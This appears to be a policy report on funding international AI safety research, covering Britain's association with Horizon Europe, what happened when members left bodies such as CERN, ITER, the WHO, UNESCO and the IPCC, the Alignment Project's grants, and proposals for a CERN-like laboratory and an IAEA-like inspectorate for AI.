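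They may well be later. In October 2026, The Guild's *Resilience must be built before crisis hits*, a statement by the heads of research universities in Europe, complained that the leaders had reached no consensus and that the draft under negotiation would cut the research budget. It called for an agreement by the end of the year. The Commission can again cover a short delay by letting researchers from partner countries apply before their agreements are ready. A long delay would leave coordinators unsure whether a partner's money will arrive, as they were with the British in 2022.

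The price will probably rise too. Association costs Britain around £2 billion a year, and the payment depends on the size of the programme. The Commission has proposed €175 billion for 2028 to 2034, against €93.5 billion for Horizon Europe. If Britain kept the same share, it would pay about £3.7 billion a year, or about £4.3 billion at the €200 billion that the Guild wants. Part of the increase is inflation, and British researchers would have more grants to compete for, but a finance minister would still see the cost nearly double while some other budget is being cut. The Guild's members include Glasgow, Warwick and King's College London, so some British universities are asking the EU for a budget that their own government would have to help pay for.

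The British government wants to stay in the EU programmes. At the joint committee on those programmes in December 2025, its officials stressed that association was important for British participation in future budget periods, according to minutes published by the European Commission. Neither side has committed to terms.

### Why the EU wants a more closed programme

The next programme will keep the name Horizon Europe, though specialists call it FP10, the tenth framework programme. It came close to disappearing, according to *Globalising FP10*, a report for the think tank CEPS (Renda, Yeung and colleagues, 2026). Until the Commission published its proposal in July 2025, it was unclear whether research would keep its own budget or become part of a new European Competitiveness Fund, which is meant to strengthen European industry. The Commission kept the research budget separate but tied it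 closely to the new fund.

Pillar II would change most. The Commission wants to spend most of its budget on competitiveness and only about €1 billion a year on problems of society, which is about 4 per cent of the €25 billion the whole programme would spend in an average year. The change would affect countries that joined only Pillar II, such as Canada and Japan, more than countries that also compete for European Research Council (ERC) grants.

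AI safety research could fall on either side of that line. A team could present work on making AI systems reliable as a way to sell better European products. A study of how a chatbot affects teenagers would look more like research on a social problem, and would compete with health and climate research for the smaller pot.

The EU has serious reasons for turning inward. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe faced a "slow agony" if it did not become more productive. European taxpayers fund much of the research that companies elsewhere turn into products, and governments want more of the factories and profits at home. Some technologies have military uses, and the EU has been more careful about who works on them since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

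The EU also expects something in return for access to its market and its money. In November 2026 it signalled that British carmakers could benefit from its "Made in Europe" rules if Britain adopted its restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Britain, EU clinch food and youth deals*. Similarly, a government that wants its laboratories to join a project on AI chips may have to copy the EU's export controls first.

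Renda and colleagues call the EU's turn to competitiveness understandable but think the EU is defining competitiveness too narrowly. Twenty-two countries were associated in April 2026. If India, Australia and Singapore joined, the partners' combined economies would be larger than the EU's, and no single government could match the combined public research budgets. They argue that the EU should treat these countries as an extension of its own strength, including in AI, quantum technology and semiconductors.

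Economic size is a weak argument on its own, because a partner with a large economy is also a more serious competitor. The argument about predictability is stronger. Renda and colleagues accept that security rules for sensitive technology are necessary, but object to officials applying them case by case. Linking the programme to the Competitiveness Fund would make access even harder to predict, since a partner might have to work out the price and access rules of two schemes. Renda's team interviewed officials and research bodies from partner countries, who have an interest in easier terms. Wellcome, a British charity, paid for the work. The British figures only partly support the team's warning that even short delays do lasting damage, because most of the fall in grants came before the exclusion.

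Times Higher Education's *New Horizon Europe rules could 'weaken collaboration with UK'* (2026) reports that the German U15, a group of large research universities, joined Britain's Russell Group in June in urging EU leaders to open the next programme to all "trusted partners". The German universities would receive none of the money British teams won, so their support suggests they expect to lose good partners if the rules tighten.

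### Who would count as a trusted partner?

The Council and the European Parliament must both agree to the Commission's proposal. The Council reached a partial position in June 2026, as governments usually do to move a law forward before they have settled its budget. The Parliament wants to let the EU designate some associated countries as "Trusted Partners".

Science Europe represents public research funders and institutes, including UKRI and the Swiss National Science Foundation. In its *FP10 Position on Novel Association*, published on 17 November 2026, it welcomes the Parliament's idea but says the idea does not fully deal with how slow association is. A label for countries that have already joined would not help a British team in early 2028 if the UK was still waiting for its agreement.

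Science Europe therefore proposes a new category of close association, open to any country with a record of sustained participation in earlier programmes and a commitment to EU values. The country would also have to protect intellectual property and personal data, and respect research integrity and academic freedom. Its participation would have to be compatible with the EU's strategic interests. Qualifying countries would have a faster procedure and could enter all calls by default, including strategic ones, with few restrictions. The EU would check from time to time that they still met the criteria.

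Britain in 2021 is a good test of whether this would work. It had taken part in every framework programme since the 1980s, and that June the Commission formally recognised its data protection as adequate. Its universities had academic freedom and its laws protected inventors. It would have met every criterion except, perhaps, the last. The Commission was then trying to keep Britain out of quantum and space projects on security grounds, and was in dispute with it over Northern Ireland. Officials could have called either issue a conflict with the EU's strategic interests and excluded Britain again.

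The last criterion would need a narrow definition, such as one limited to named technologies, or the whole scheme would depend on a political judgement. Sustained participation needs defining too. A strict reading would exclude three members of the Network, because Japan became associated only in 2026, and Canada and South Korea shortly before.

EU governments also have a reason to refuse an automatic right to compete. Control over access to research gave the EU leverage in negotiations over Northern Ireland and over its treaty with Switzerland, and an automatic right would give most of that up. A faster procedure would not weaken that leverage, so it has a better chance of being adopted.

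### What the November 2026 summit settled

The EU and the UK held their second summit since Brexit in Brussels on 20 November 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) records that they had reviewed their trade agreement, as it required after five years, and found that it works effectively despite some barriers. Neither side asked to reopen the agreement, which is also the basis for the UK's association with EU research programmes.

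The main new item for AI is a Digital Partnership, which the EU and UK intend to launch early in 2027. Paragraph 54 of their joint statement, quoted in techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, lists areas the partnership "could cover", including quantum technology, online safety, digital identity and "artificial intelligence, including AI security and safety". The paragraph does not commit either side to a joint test, a budget or staff.

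The EU already has digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, all members of the Network. These are political agreements that come with no grants, so a British one would add little if it only brought together officials who already meet through the Network. It could add more by combining the two sides' strengths. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a legal power, which the British institute lacks, to demand access to general-purpose models in order to evaluate them. The British institute has more experience of testing frontier models than almost any other public body. If an agreement let British testers work on the Commission's evaluations, Britain would have a route to models that does not depend on the goodwill of companies or the White House, although American export controls could still restrict it.

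The two sides would have to work around their different approaches to regulating AI, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes in its review of their digital cooperation. The summit statement protects those differences. ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* quotes a passage on working together in science, research, technology and innovation "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". Joint tests are compatible with that condition, since two governments can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether to restrict it.

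The passage on science states an intention, and the British government did not present the summit as a step for research. Its announcement, *'Costs cut': Prime Minister secures deal with EU to cut costs*, covers deals on food, carbon markets and travel for young people, and mentions neither Horizon Europe nor the Digital Partnership. The two sides had taken a more specific step on research in May, when they agreed to open talks on British access to the European Innovation Council's investment fund, according to the UK government's *Joint statement following a meeting between the President of the European Commission* (2026).

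The UK will also rejoin Erasmus+, the EU's exchange programme for students and staff. The two sides finished negotiations in December 2025, according to the UK government's *UK-EU* (2025), and the first call open to Britain began on 18 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough*. The agreement covers only 2027, the last year of the seven-year cycle that Erasmus+ shares with Horizon Europe, so Britain will then need new terms for both.

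The UK and the EU will also set up a dialogue on economic security, which may help British teams with calls that are now closed to them. They plan to use it to cooperate on export controls and on stopping sensitive technology from leaking abroad. Fear of such leaks is one of the EU's main reasons for restricting projects. If British controls came to match European ones, the Commission would find it harder to justify excluding British laboratories.

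A dispute over student fees could delay much of this. EU governments want their students to pay the same fees as British students at British universities, where international fees are often three times as high. Britain has offered only a reduction, and the two sides gave themselves six months to agree. Diplomats and EU officials told the German news agency dpa that the summit's projects will go ahead only once the fees are settled (*EU und Grossbritannien rücken näher zusammen*, cash.ch). It is unclear whether that includes the Digital Partnership. If it does, the fee dispute could hold up joint work on AI testing, much as the dispute over Northern Ireland once held up cancer research.

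### Five options for a country that has left

| Option | Cost | Speed | Scope | What a political dispute can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full association | About £2 billion a year for Britain, probably more from 2028 | Ten months for Britain once the main dispute was over | Grants and project leadership in every field, no vote, some calls closed | Block it whenever a new programme starts |
| Association to some parts | A little over half as much for Pillar II | Similar | Either joint projects or individual grants, depending on the deal | The same, though the EU may leave part of the programme open |
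| Sector partnership on AI | Staff time | Months | AI only, no grants | Stop the meetings at any time |
| Bilateral agreements | Whatever the two governments choose | Months | One partner country each | Only a dispute with that partner matters |
| Renewed EU membership | Several billion pounds a year, net, for Britain | Years, and probably not before the 2030s | Everything, with a vote | Hard to end from outside, but the EU can still suspend funds |

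Full association is the only one of the first four that lets researchers compete for large grants in every field and lead projects across Europe. Its weak point is the seven-year cycle. A government cannot remove this risk alone, but it can reduce it by settling other disputes before 2028 and promising early to pay for any gap.

Partial association can lead to full association, as it did for Switzerland between 2014 and 2017. Renda and colleagues report that Canada and New Zealand, which joined only Pillar II, tripled or quadrupled their participation within a year. Which part a country chooses matters for AI safety. Pillar II brings foreign partners, but the EU is turning it towards its own industry and is most likely to close funding calls on sensitive technology there. Individual grants are safer from both, but a researcher can hold one without any colleagues abroad.

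Most researchers in poorer countries already qualify for EU money, so association is the wrong comparison for these countries. Yet only €1 in every €99 from Horizon Europe goes to organisations in low- and middle-income countries, and more than a third of the eligible countries have received nothing. Renda and colleagues think such countries first need help building laboratories, which other EU funds are better placed to give.

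A sector partnership on AI is quick to set up and costs almost nothing. It may be too small for anyone to use as leverage, but its size also makes it easy to neglect. A modest joint fund or a few shared posts would make it much more valuable, because someone would then notice if it stopped.

Bilateral agreements are the best way to keep research going during a dispute with the EU. Britain and Canada renewed theirs after both had changed prime minister, and a British agreement with France would not be formally tied to a dispute in Brussels. But a country would need many of them to replace one EU programme, and each has its own paperwork. Countries can also join single facilities. The UK is joining four European Research Infrastructure Consortia, organisations with their own membership that run shared research facilities, according to the UK government's *UK redoubles Horizon push as Kyle forges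 deeper R&I links with EU*. Two of them serve Holocaust research and the study of heritage. Nobody has set one up for testing AI, but the legal form exists, and members could keep using the facility while their governments argued about the next framework programme.

Rejoining the EU would end the renegotiation every seven years and give the country a vote on the programme's rules. Britain is a long way from doing so. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said it should consider options including rejoining, but called the November deal "probably the limit" before the next general election, due by mid-2029. Nigel Farage, leader of the anti-EU party Reform UK, has promised to campaign to preserve Brexit. Finland, one of the fastest countries to join, took almost three years from application to membership. If Britain applied soon after an election in 2029 and moved as quickly, it would join in 2032,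 more than halfway through the next programme.

Researchers in member countries can lose funding too. In December 2022, EU governments barred new grants, including those from Horizon Europe, to Hungarian universities run by public interest trusts, because they feared conflicts of interest and misuse of EU funds.

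## What happens to an international scientific body when a member leaves?

Horizon Europe carried on without Britain and Switzerland because EU members pay for most of it. Other international bodies have lost members they depended on much more. The United States provided about 18 per cent of the World Health Organization's (WHO) funding before it gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave, and the WHO then planned to cut almost a quarter of its staff. The WHO still exists, though, and most organisations survive when a member leaves.

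### How often countries leave and come back

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The rate has not risen recently. Governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave, and some threats work. In 2018 Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. He won lower costs and dropped the threat before the withdrawal took effect.

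Countries that leave tend to want different policies from the other members, or to be losing power relative to them, which gives them a reason to bargain before their position weakens further. About half of them return, though an earlier study by the same researchers put the figure at 40 per cent. A return can take decades. The United States announced in 1919 that it was leaving the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which coordinates marine research, and rejoined in 1971.

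That earlier study, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), follows 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. An organisation counts as dead if it falls below three members, closes its secretariat or goes ten years without a full meeting. The statistical model estimates each organisation's risk of dying in a given year, allowing for factors such as size and type of work, and tests whether a withdrawal the year before changed that risk.

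The departure of an average member made no clear difference, nor did several departures at once. Technical and scientific organisations had about half the risk of economic ones. A founding member's departure raised the risk roughly fivefold, but this estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an increase of between 1.4 times and almost 20 times.

Founders may also leave because an organisation is already failing. The treaty behind the International Tin Council, which tried to keep tin prices up, expired in 1982. The United States and Brazil, both founders, did not sign the next one, so they left without having to give notice. The council ended in 1990, mainly because new technology and tin from non-members had pushed prices down. Countries associated with an EU framework programme have the same chance to leave every seven years.

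The study's most surprising finding is that organisations are less likely to die after a rich member leaves, perhaps because the others unite or make reforms, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The model's estimate of the risk is almost exactly zero, which usually happens when no organisation in the data died in the year after such a departure. That is good evidence that organisations don't collapse at once, but it doesn't show that losing a rich member helps them. Five of the 51 organisations that lost one eventually died. The United States was a founder and the richest member of several bodies it has left, so the findings on founders and rich members predict opposite effects in the cases that matter most here.

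Survival is a low bar, because an organisation that loses half its budget and stops its most useful work still counts as surviving if it keeps a secretariat and holds meetings.

### CERN: one member left over money, one partner over a war

Each CERN member pays a share of the budget based on its average national income over three years, and the council revises the shares every three years. A country's bill can rise sharply when the budget grows, even if its economy doesn't. If a member pays 3 per cent and the budget goes from 200 million Swiss francs to 300 million, its bill goes from 6 million to 9 million. Under the CERN convention, the council can reduce a member's payment in special circumstances, such as low income per person, but only with a two-thirds majority.

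According to CERN's *Spain quits*, Spain paid 50 per cent less than its full share in 1964, 35 per cent less in 1965 and 20 per cent less in 1966. In September 1966 it asked for a new 35 per cent reduction from 1967, and the finance committee refused. Spain later gave notice, then asked CERN to suspend the notice while it looked for a way to stay. In June 1969 it reported that it had found none, and its departure took effect retroactively from 31 December 1968.

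Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) says Spain left because it could not afford its share of a budget that was rising to pay for a new accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron. Spain was one of the smaller contributors, and the other members built the accelerator without it. Spain applied to return once CERN expected its budget to stay flat for four years, and became a member again in 1983. CERN's *Spain rejoins* calls Spain's return the "renaissance" of particle physics in the country, which started a national programme in the field the same year.

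CERN's convention discourages countries from leaving to avoid paying for a machine and then rejoining when it is ready. A country that joins late must help pay for equipment the other members have already bought, which reduces their bills. Admission also needs a unanimous vote. A member that has left gets no share of any surplus if CERN later closes.

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and had a cooperation agreement that renewed itself every five years unless one side gave six months' notice. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2023 CERN's council decided to let the agreement expire, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024. CERN's agreement with Belarus had ended that June.

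CERN waited almost three years for the agreements to expire, which gave the experiments time to reassign the Russian teams' work. Fewer than 500 of CERN's roughly 17,000 researchers would be affected, according to a CERN spokesman quoted in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. That number had fallen below 350 by the week of the cut-off, according to The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024).

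The rule applied to a scientist's employer, so a Russian physicist at a German university could continue. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, because that laboratory is itself an international organisation. Ukraine objected, since the laboratory is in Russia.

### ITER: paying in parts instead of cash

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The United States, the EU, Japan and Russia designed it together in the 1990s. Congress then stopped funding the American part, and the United States left in 1999, when its commitment to the design work ran out. The other three continued with a smaller reactor at about half the original cost. The United States rejoined in 2003, before construction began.

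The seven members signed a treaty in 2006 that makes leaving much harder. No member could withdraw for the first ten years, and the EU, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that does leave still owes its full share of the construction cost.

The ITER treaty could not force Congress to pay on time. For the 2008 financial year, Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the government had requested. The United States was still legally a member in good standing, but it did much less than it had promised.

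The EU provides about 45 per cent of contributions to ITER and the other six members about 9 per cent each. Members make about 90 per cent of their contributions in kind, by building components at home and shipping them to France. This keeps jobs and contracts in each member country, so each government has a domestic industry arguing for ITER. It also means one member's delay can hold up everyone, because the reactor can't run without parts such as its magnets.

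In-kind payment also makes members hard to replace. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended its cooperation with CERN, but Russia stayed in ITER and later delivered one of the reactor's large ring-shaped magnets. One reason is probably that its partners needed its components.

### The WHO: losing the largest payer

The WHO's constitution has no exit clause. Fletcher (2026), in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, explains that the drafters left one out because they wanted every country to take part in fighting disease. The United States is the exception because, when it joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the country had met its financial obligations for the current year.

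The United States has used this right twice. It gave notice in July 2020, but the Biden administration retracted that notice on 20 January 2021, its first day in office, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2021). The second notice reached the UN on 22 January 2025. The government did not retract it and declared its departure complete a year later.

Whether the United States has legally left is still in dispute. It did not pay its dues for 2024 or 2025, which were $130.3 million each year, and the WHO argues that it therefore hasn't met the 1948 condition. Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization* reports that an American official told Reuters the law does not require payment before departure. In May 2026, diplomats at the WHO's annual assembly preferred to leave the question open, according to The Standard's *WHO kicks off annual assembly amid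 hantavirus, Ebola crises* (2026).

When the Soviet Union and several of its allies declared in 1949 and 1950 that they had left the WHO, the other members only took note. All of them had returned by 1956, and they paid only a symbolic sum for the years they had missed. TAG24's *Argentina takes another big step in WHO withdrawal* reports that the 2026 assembly used the 1950 wording again when Argentina followed the United States out. Because the wording is vague, a later American government could resume its seat without applying for membership, although it would still have to settle the debt.

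The money is harder to replace. According to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*, the United States paid the WHO an average of $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million a year in voluntary contributions. About five-sixths of the money was voluntary, so the United States could stop paying it without owing anything.

The WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, down 21 per cent from the $5.3 billion first proposed, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025). That compares the budget with a plan, so it overstates the fall in actual spending. The WHO still halved its senior management. Health Policy Watch reports that staff numbers had fallen 9.4 per cent by December 2025 and were due to fall by nearly a quarter by the middle of 2026, and that governments were worried about the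 agency's ability to respond to outbreaks.

The other members responded in May 2025 by raising their assessed contributions, the compulsory dues, by 20 per cent (WHO, 2025), the second such rise in two budgets. The increases are part of a plan that predates the American notice, to raise the dues from 16 per cent of the core budget to 50 per cent by 2030, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*. Members still have to approve three more rises, the next in 2027.

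By February 2026 the WHO had raised about 85 per cent of its core budget. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the agency would be "in a far worse situation" without the higher dues, UN News (2026) reports. The shortfall was in emergency preparedness, drug-resistant infections and climate, where the benefits are long-term and shared between countries. No single country has taken the place of the United States. China now pays the most in dues, but its voluntary contributions were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

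The United States also lost its place in the WHO's technical groups and access to other countries' data, which could give early warning of a pandemic. American officials acknowledge that they have not resolved the loss of data.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that America's departure may have made it easier for the remaining members to agree on the 2025 pandemic treaty. That may be true of the main text, but a year later rich and developing countries still disagreed about a key part of the treaty, so the United States was not the only obstacle.

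### UNESCO: the money left before the member

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has been through the most American withdrawals. The United States gave notice in 1983, left at the end of 1984 and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. It gave notice again in July 2025 and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026, because under UNESCO's constitution a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year after the notice.

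UNESCO lost about a quarter of its budget when the United States first left. Britain left a year later and stayed away until 1997. The United States came back after UNESCO had cut costs and changed its hiring, although President George W. Bush also wanted international support for a war in Iraq.

The most damaging break came while the United States was still a member of UNESCO. In 2011 UNESCO admitted Palestine, and American laws from the 1990s barred the government from funding any UN agency that did so. The United States stopped paying its dues, which were 22 per cent of the total, and lost its vote two years later. For 2014 and 2015, UNESCO planned to spend $507 million of an approved budget of $653 million. The United States formally left in 2018, seven years after it stopped paying. When it returned in 2023, it agreed to pay off a debt of more than $600 million.

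UNESCO used those years to find other funders. In July 2025 its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, said the United States provided only 8 per cent of UNESCO's total budget, including voluntary contributions. The third US departure should therefore harm UNESCO much less than the first did.

### The IPCC: when the government goes and the scientists stay

The IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, has no laboratory and only a small staff. Hundreds of scientists write its reports without pay. Every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization belongs to the IPCC, and its rules provide no procedure for leaving. Governments contribute voluntarily to a small trust fund. When the first Trump administration stopped contributing, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised in 2017 that Europe would cover the gap.

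The second Trump administration went further. In February 2025 it kept its officials away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou and ended the contract for an American team that supported one of the three main reports. The governments that attended agreed on the outlines of all three reports, but a dispute among them prevented agreement on a timetable. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC.

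Scientists can usually become IPCC authors only if a government or an observer organisation nominates them. In the American government's absence, a group of universities with observer status, organised through the American Geophysical Union, collected nominations. The IPCC included Americans among the scientists it chose to write its next assessment.

The universities could not replace everything. Rich countries normally pay for their own authors' travel, so the American authors had to find the money elsewhere. Government scientists, who run many of the best climate records and models, are the least free to take part. The United States also gives up its say when governments approve the summaries line by line, which gives the remaining governments, some with large oil industries, more influence over the wording.

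| Body and departure | Exit rule | Share of budget | What stopped | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN: Spain, 1968 | Takes effect at the end of the financial year after the notice | Small, set by national income | Spain's share in building the next accelerator | 1983 |
| ITER: United States, 1999 | Then, a commitment that ran out; now, none for ten years and construction costs still due | One of four partners | The full-size design | 2003 |
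| WHO: United States, 2026 | One year's notice, with dues paid | About 18 per cent | Nearly a quarter of jobs due to go; emergency work weakened | None planned |
| UNESCO: United States, 1984, 2018 and 2026 | Takes effect at the end of the year after the notice | About 25, 22 and 8 per cent | More than a fifth of planned spending after the 2011 freeze | 2003 and 2023 |
| IPCC: United States, 2026 | No procedure | Voluntary and small | Official American support | None planned |

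### Which design features seem to matter?

Five bodies are too few to prove anything, especially since the United States was the departing country in four of them. They do suggest some features that make a departure less damaging, though each feature has an exception.

Compulsory dues seem safer than voluntary money. The WHO has no claim to the voluntary five-sixths of its American income that it lost, but it still has a claim to the dues. Its other members could also raise their dues by a known percentage in a single vote. UNESCO's dues were compulsory too, but the United States paid nothing for seven years because its own law forbade it. Because the dues were compulsory, though, UNESCO had a debt to collect when the United States wanted to return.

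The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) survived losing a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996, though the WHO's experience shows that depending heavily on one payer is dangerous. UNIDO cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Its worst run of departures came after Britain left in 2012, when eight more countries followed within five years. So a smaller member's departure can do more damage than the largest payer's if other members share its complaints and were waiting for someone to go first.

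Notice periods give a government time to change its mind or lose an election. The first American notice to the WHO ran from July 2020 to July 2021 and included a presidential election. The second also lasted a year, but it began just after an election, and the government did not change its mind. The United States stopped paying long before the notice expired, so the WHO did not get a year of funding while it adjusted. A notice period protects an organisation only if the member keeps paying during it. Most organisations have notice periods of six to twelve months, which are usually too short to include an election.

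A shared machine in one place helps because the remaining members can go on using it and a country that leaves knows what it is missing. Spain rejoined CERN partly for this reason, although only when the price had stopped rising. The IPCC has lasted more than 35 years despite owning almost nothing. Its main asset is that governments and scientists accept its reports, and a rival would need years to earn the same trust.

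Finally, a body does better if scientists can take part without their government. That kept Americans in the IPCC and let some Russian physicists stay at CERN. The line between scientists and governments isn't always clear, though. Fletcher reports that in 2025, after the United States had given notice that it was leaving the WHO, government scientists from its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still took part in the WHO meeting that chooses the strains for the seasonal flu vaccine. Their government allowed it, presumably because Americans need the vaccine too.

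### How far do these lessons carry over to AI?

Particle physics is the weaker comparison. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so members can share nearly everything. Institutes that test AI for hacking or weapons skills can't be that open. A country that left a joint AI project might also lose little if its own companies had the best models, so the United States would have less reason to return than Spain had to rejoin CERN.

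Health is a closer comparison for AI safety. A flu sample is most useful when a country shares it quickly, and so is a warning that a new model can break into computer systems. In both fields, a country that leaves can lose early warnings from others. But the WHO's flu work depends on samples that governments and their laboratories hold, whereas an AI company can decide for itself whether to show anyone a model.

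The Network of AI safety institutes has no common budget, so no member's departure would cause a financial crisis like the WHO's. Its reliance on Britain and Singapore makes it more like ITER, which loses a component if a partner leaves. Most of its members' experts are public employees, so they would probably have to leave with their governments. The International AI Safety Report is better protected because, like the IPCC, it can keep its American authors without their government's backing.

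The biggest difference between these cases and AI safety is how fast the field changes. The countries that came back had been away for four to nineteen years, which was a serious but tolerable loss for physics or education. An AI safety institute that left the Network for four years would miss several generations of models, and the tests it knew how to run would be out of date when it returned.

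## What would a lasting international programme of AI safety research look like, and who would pay?

A lasting international programme of AI safety research would need to give countries good reasons to stay, and have enough money and staff to continue if one leaves. Governments have not built one. They spend most of their AI safety research money on their own institutes, and the main fund that supports researchers across borders has held only one round of grants.

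### What governments spend now

Britain spends much more on its institute than the United States spends on its own. In July 2026 ministers decided to move the British institute into the office that serves the prime minister and cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The move brings the institute closer to decision-makers, but also makes it easier for a new prime minister to change its work.

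Canada is putting 150 million Canadian dollars into Yoshua Bengio's efforts to build safer AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. Other countries may benefit from the results, but they don't help run the project and have no duty to pay for it.

Horizon Europe's spending on AI safety is hard to add up because it is spread across funding calls on broader subjects, but it is probably small. Ten grants of the maximum size under the European Innovation Council's topic on trustworthy AI would total €40 million, less than 0.05 per cent of the programme's budget.

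### The Alignment Project and its missing second round

The Alignment Project, which the British institute launched in July 2025, is the closest thing to an international fund. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, including when nobody is checking. According to the UK government, partners can pay for research grants, provide cloud computing or invest in start-ups that work on alignment.

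The project had nine backers in the UK government's original grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, and now has sixteen. They include public bodies from the UK, Canada and Australia, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Winners could also get advice from the institute's alignment researchers and computing time.

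Researchers outside Britain could apply to the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question from an international applicant with no British company or charity number, and the first winners came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

The timetable was fast for public funding. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) gave researchers six weeks to submit an outline. The institute planned to choose a shortlist a week later, and each shortlisted team then had four weeks to finish its application with help from a research sponsor. The institute promised a decision within three to five weeks after that, so a team could have a result less than four months after the call opened.

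After the first round, the AI Security Institute said the next would open in summer 2026. It has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. No partner had to leave for this to happen. The Canadian and Australian governments had joined a project rather than an organisation with a budget, so they had no vote on holding a second round.

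The institute may also be the wrong body to run a permanent fund. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it should avoid becoming a research funder because its technical staff are its most important asset and it could easily overstretch them. Running a large grant competition takes them away from testing models. A separate office with its own small staff would cost more, but it could keep funding research when the institute had more urgent work.

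Some people are uneasy about the project taking company money. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the first round, which is close to the share of UNESCO's dues that the United States paid before it stopped. Several of the companies funding the project also build the models that the British institute tests. They could favour research that makes their products easier to sell, or stop paying after an embarrassing result. Researchers who hope for another grant may also be reluctant to embarrass them.

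But without OpenAI, the first round would have had about £21 million. Companies also have computing power that universities can't afford. The programme should limit their influence without refusing their help. A fund could pool all contributions before choosing projects, give companies no vote on the winners, ask them to pay several years in advance and limit each one to, say, a tenth of the budget. Governments should pay for all model testing. A levy set by law would be better still, because a company couldn't withdraw it.

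### A laboratory like CERN

Politicians and researchers who call for a "CERN for AI" don't always say whether the laboratory would build frontier models or only study them. A laboratory that built them would be one of the most expensive scientific projects in history.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a programme led by the United States. American companies and allied governments would start with a pilot project and put in more money if it worked. They would then bring the remaining private projects into it, and finally negotiate agreements with adversaries. Members would join mainly for access to advanced chips.

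Belfield estimated that, if the trends of 2024 continued, the largest possible training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Building up to it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. The other members couldn't replace the American share, so the laboratory would not survive if the United States left.

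A joint laboratory could also speed up the development of dangerous abilities, since its staff would be trying to build the world's most capable model. Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer, more secure and less prone to misuse than rival projects run by companies or single governments. In 2024 no AI company's security could reliably stop criminal gangs from stealing its models, and one well-guarded site would be easier to protect than many.

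This reply works only if the private projects close. If even one leading company stayed outside, the laboratory would add another competitor to the race. The American government has shown no sign of asking its companies to merge their training, so for now the objection is stronger than the reply.

A laboratory that only studied models would avoid most of this danger, because its staff would not be trying to build stronger models. It could hire researchers from every member country, rent computing power, and test safety methods on open-weight models. It would need contracts with companies to study newer models.

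The laboratory would be easier to keep going than a frontier project but harder than CERN. CERN's members can use an accelerator for decades after paying for it. AI chips fall behind within a few years, so members would have to keep buying or renting new ones, and they would notice a missing contribution much sooner.

### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would have two roles. It would promote research and share the benefits of AI, and it would check that countries were controlling the risks.

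The agency would work mainly through national regulators. A country would first require companies to tell the government before any very large training run. Its regulator would check the company's security and test results. The agency would then certify that the regulator was doing its job. Under a separate agreement, countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

Inspectors would also need to find undeclared training runs. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be in use for a secret training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

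The agency would need little computing power of its own, but it would need records of who owns the chips, reports from large data centres, and the right to visit those centres. The chip industry makes this easier because many of the steps in making advanced chips can each be done by only one to three companies in the world. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that governments control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons has between six and 59 manufacturers.

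Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less useful if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips, or if developers could spread the training over many small sites.

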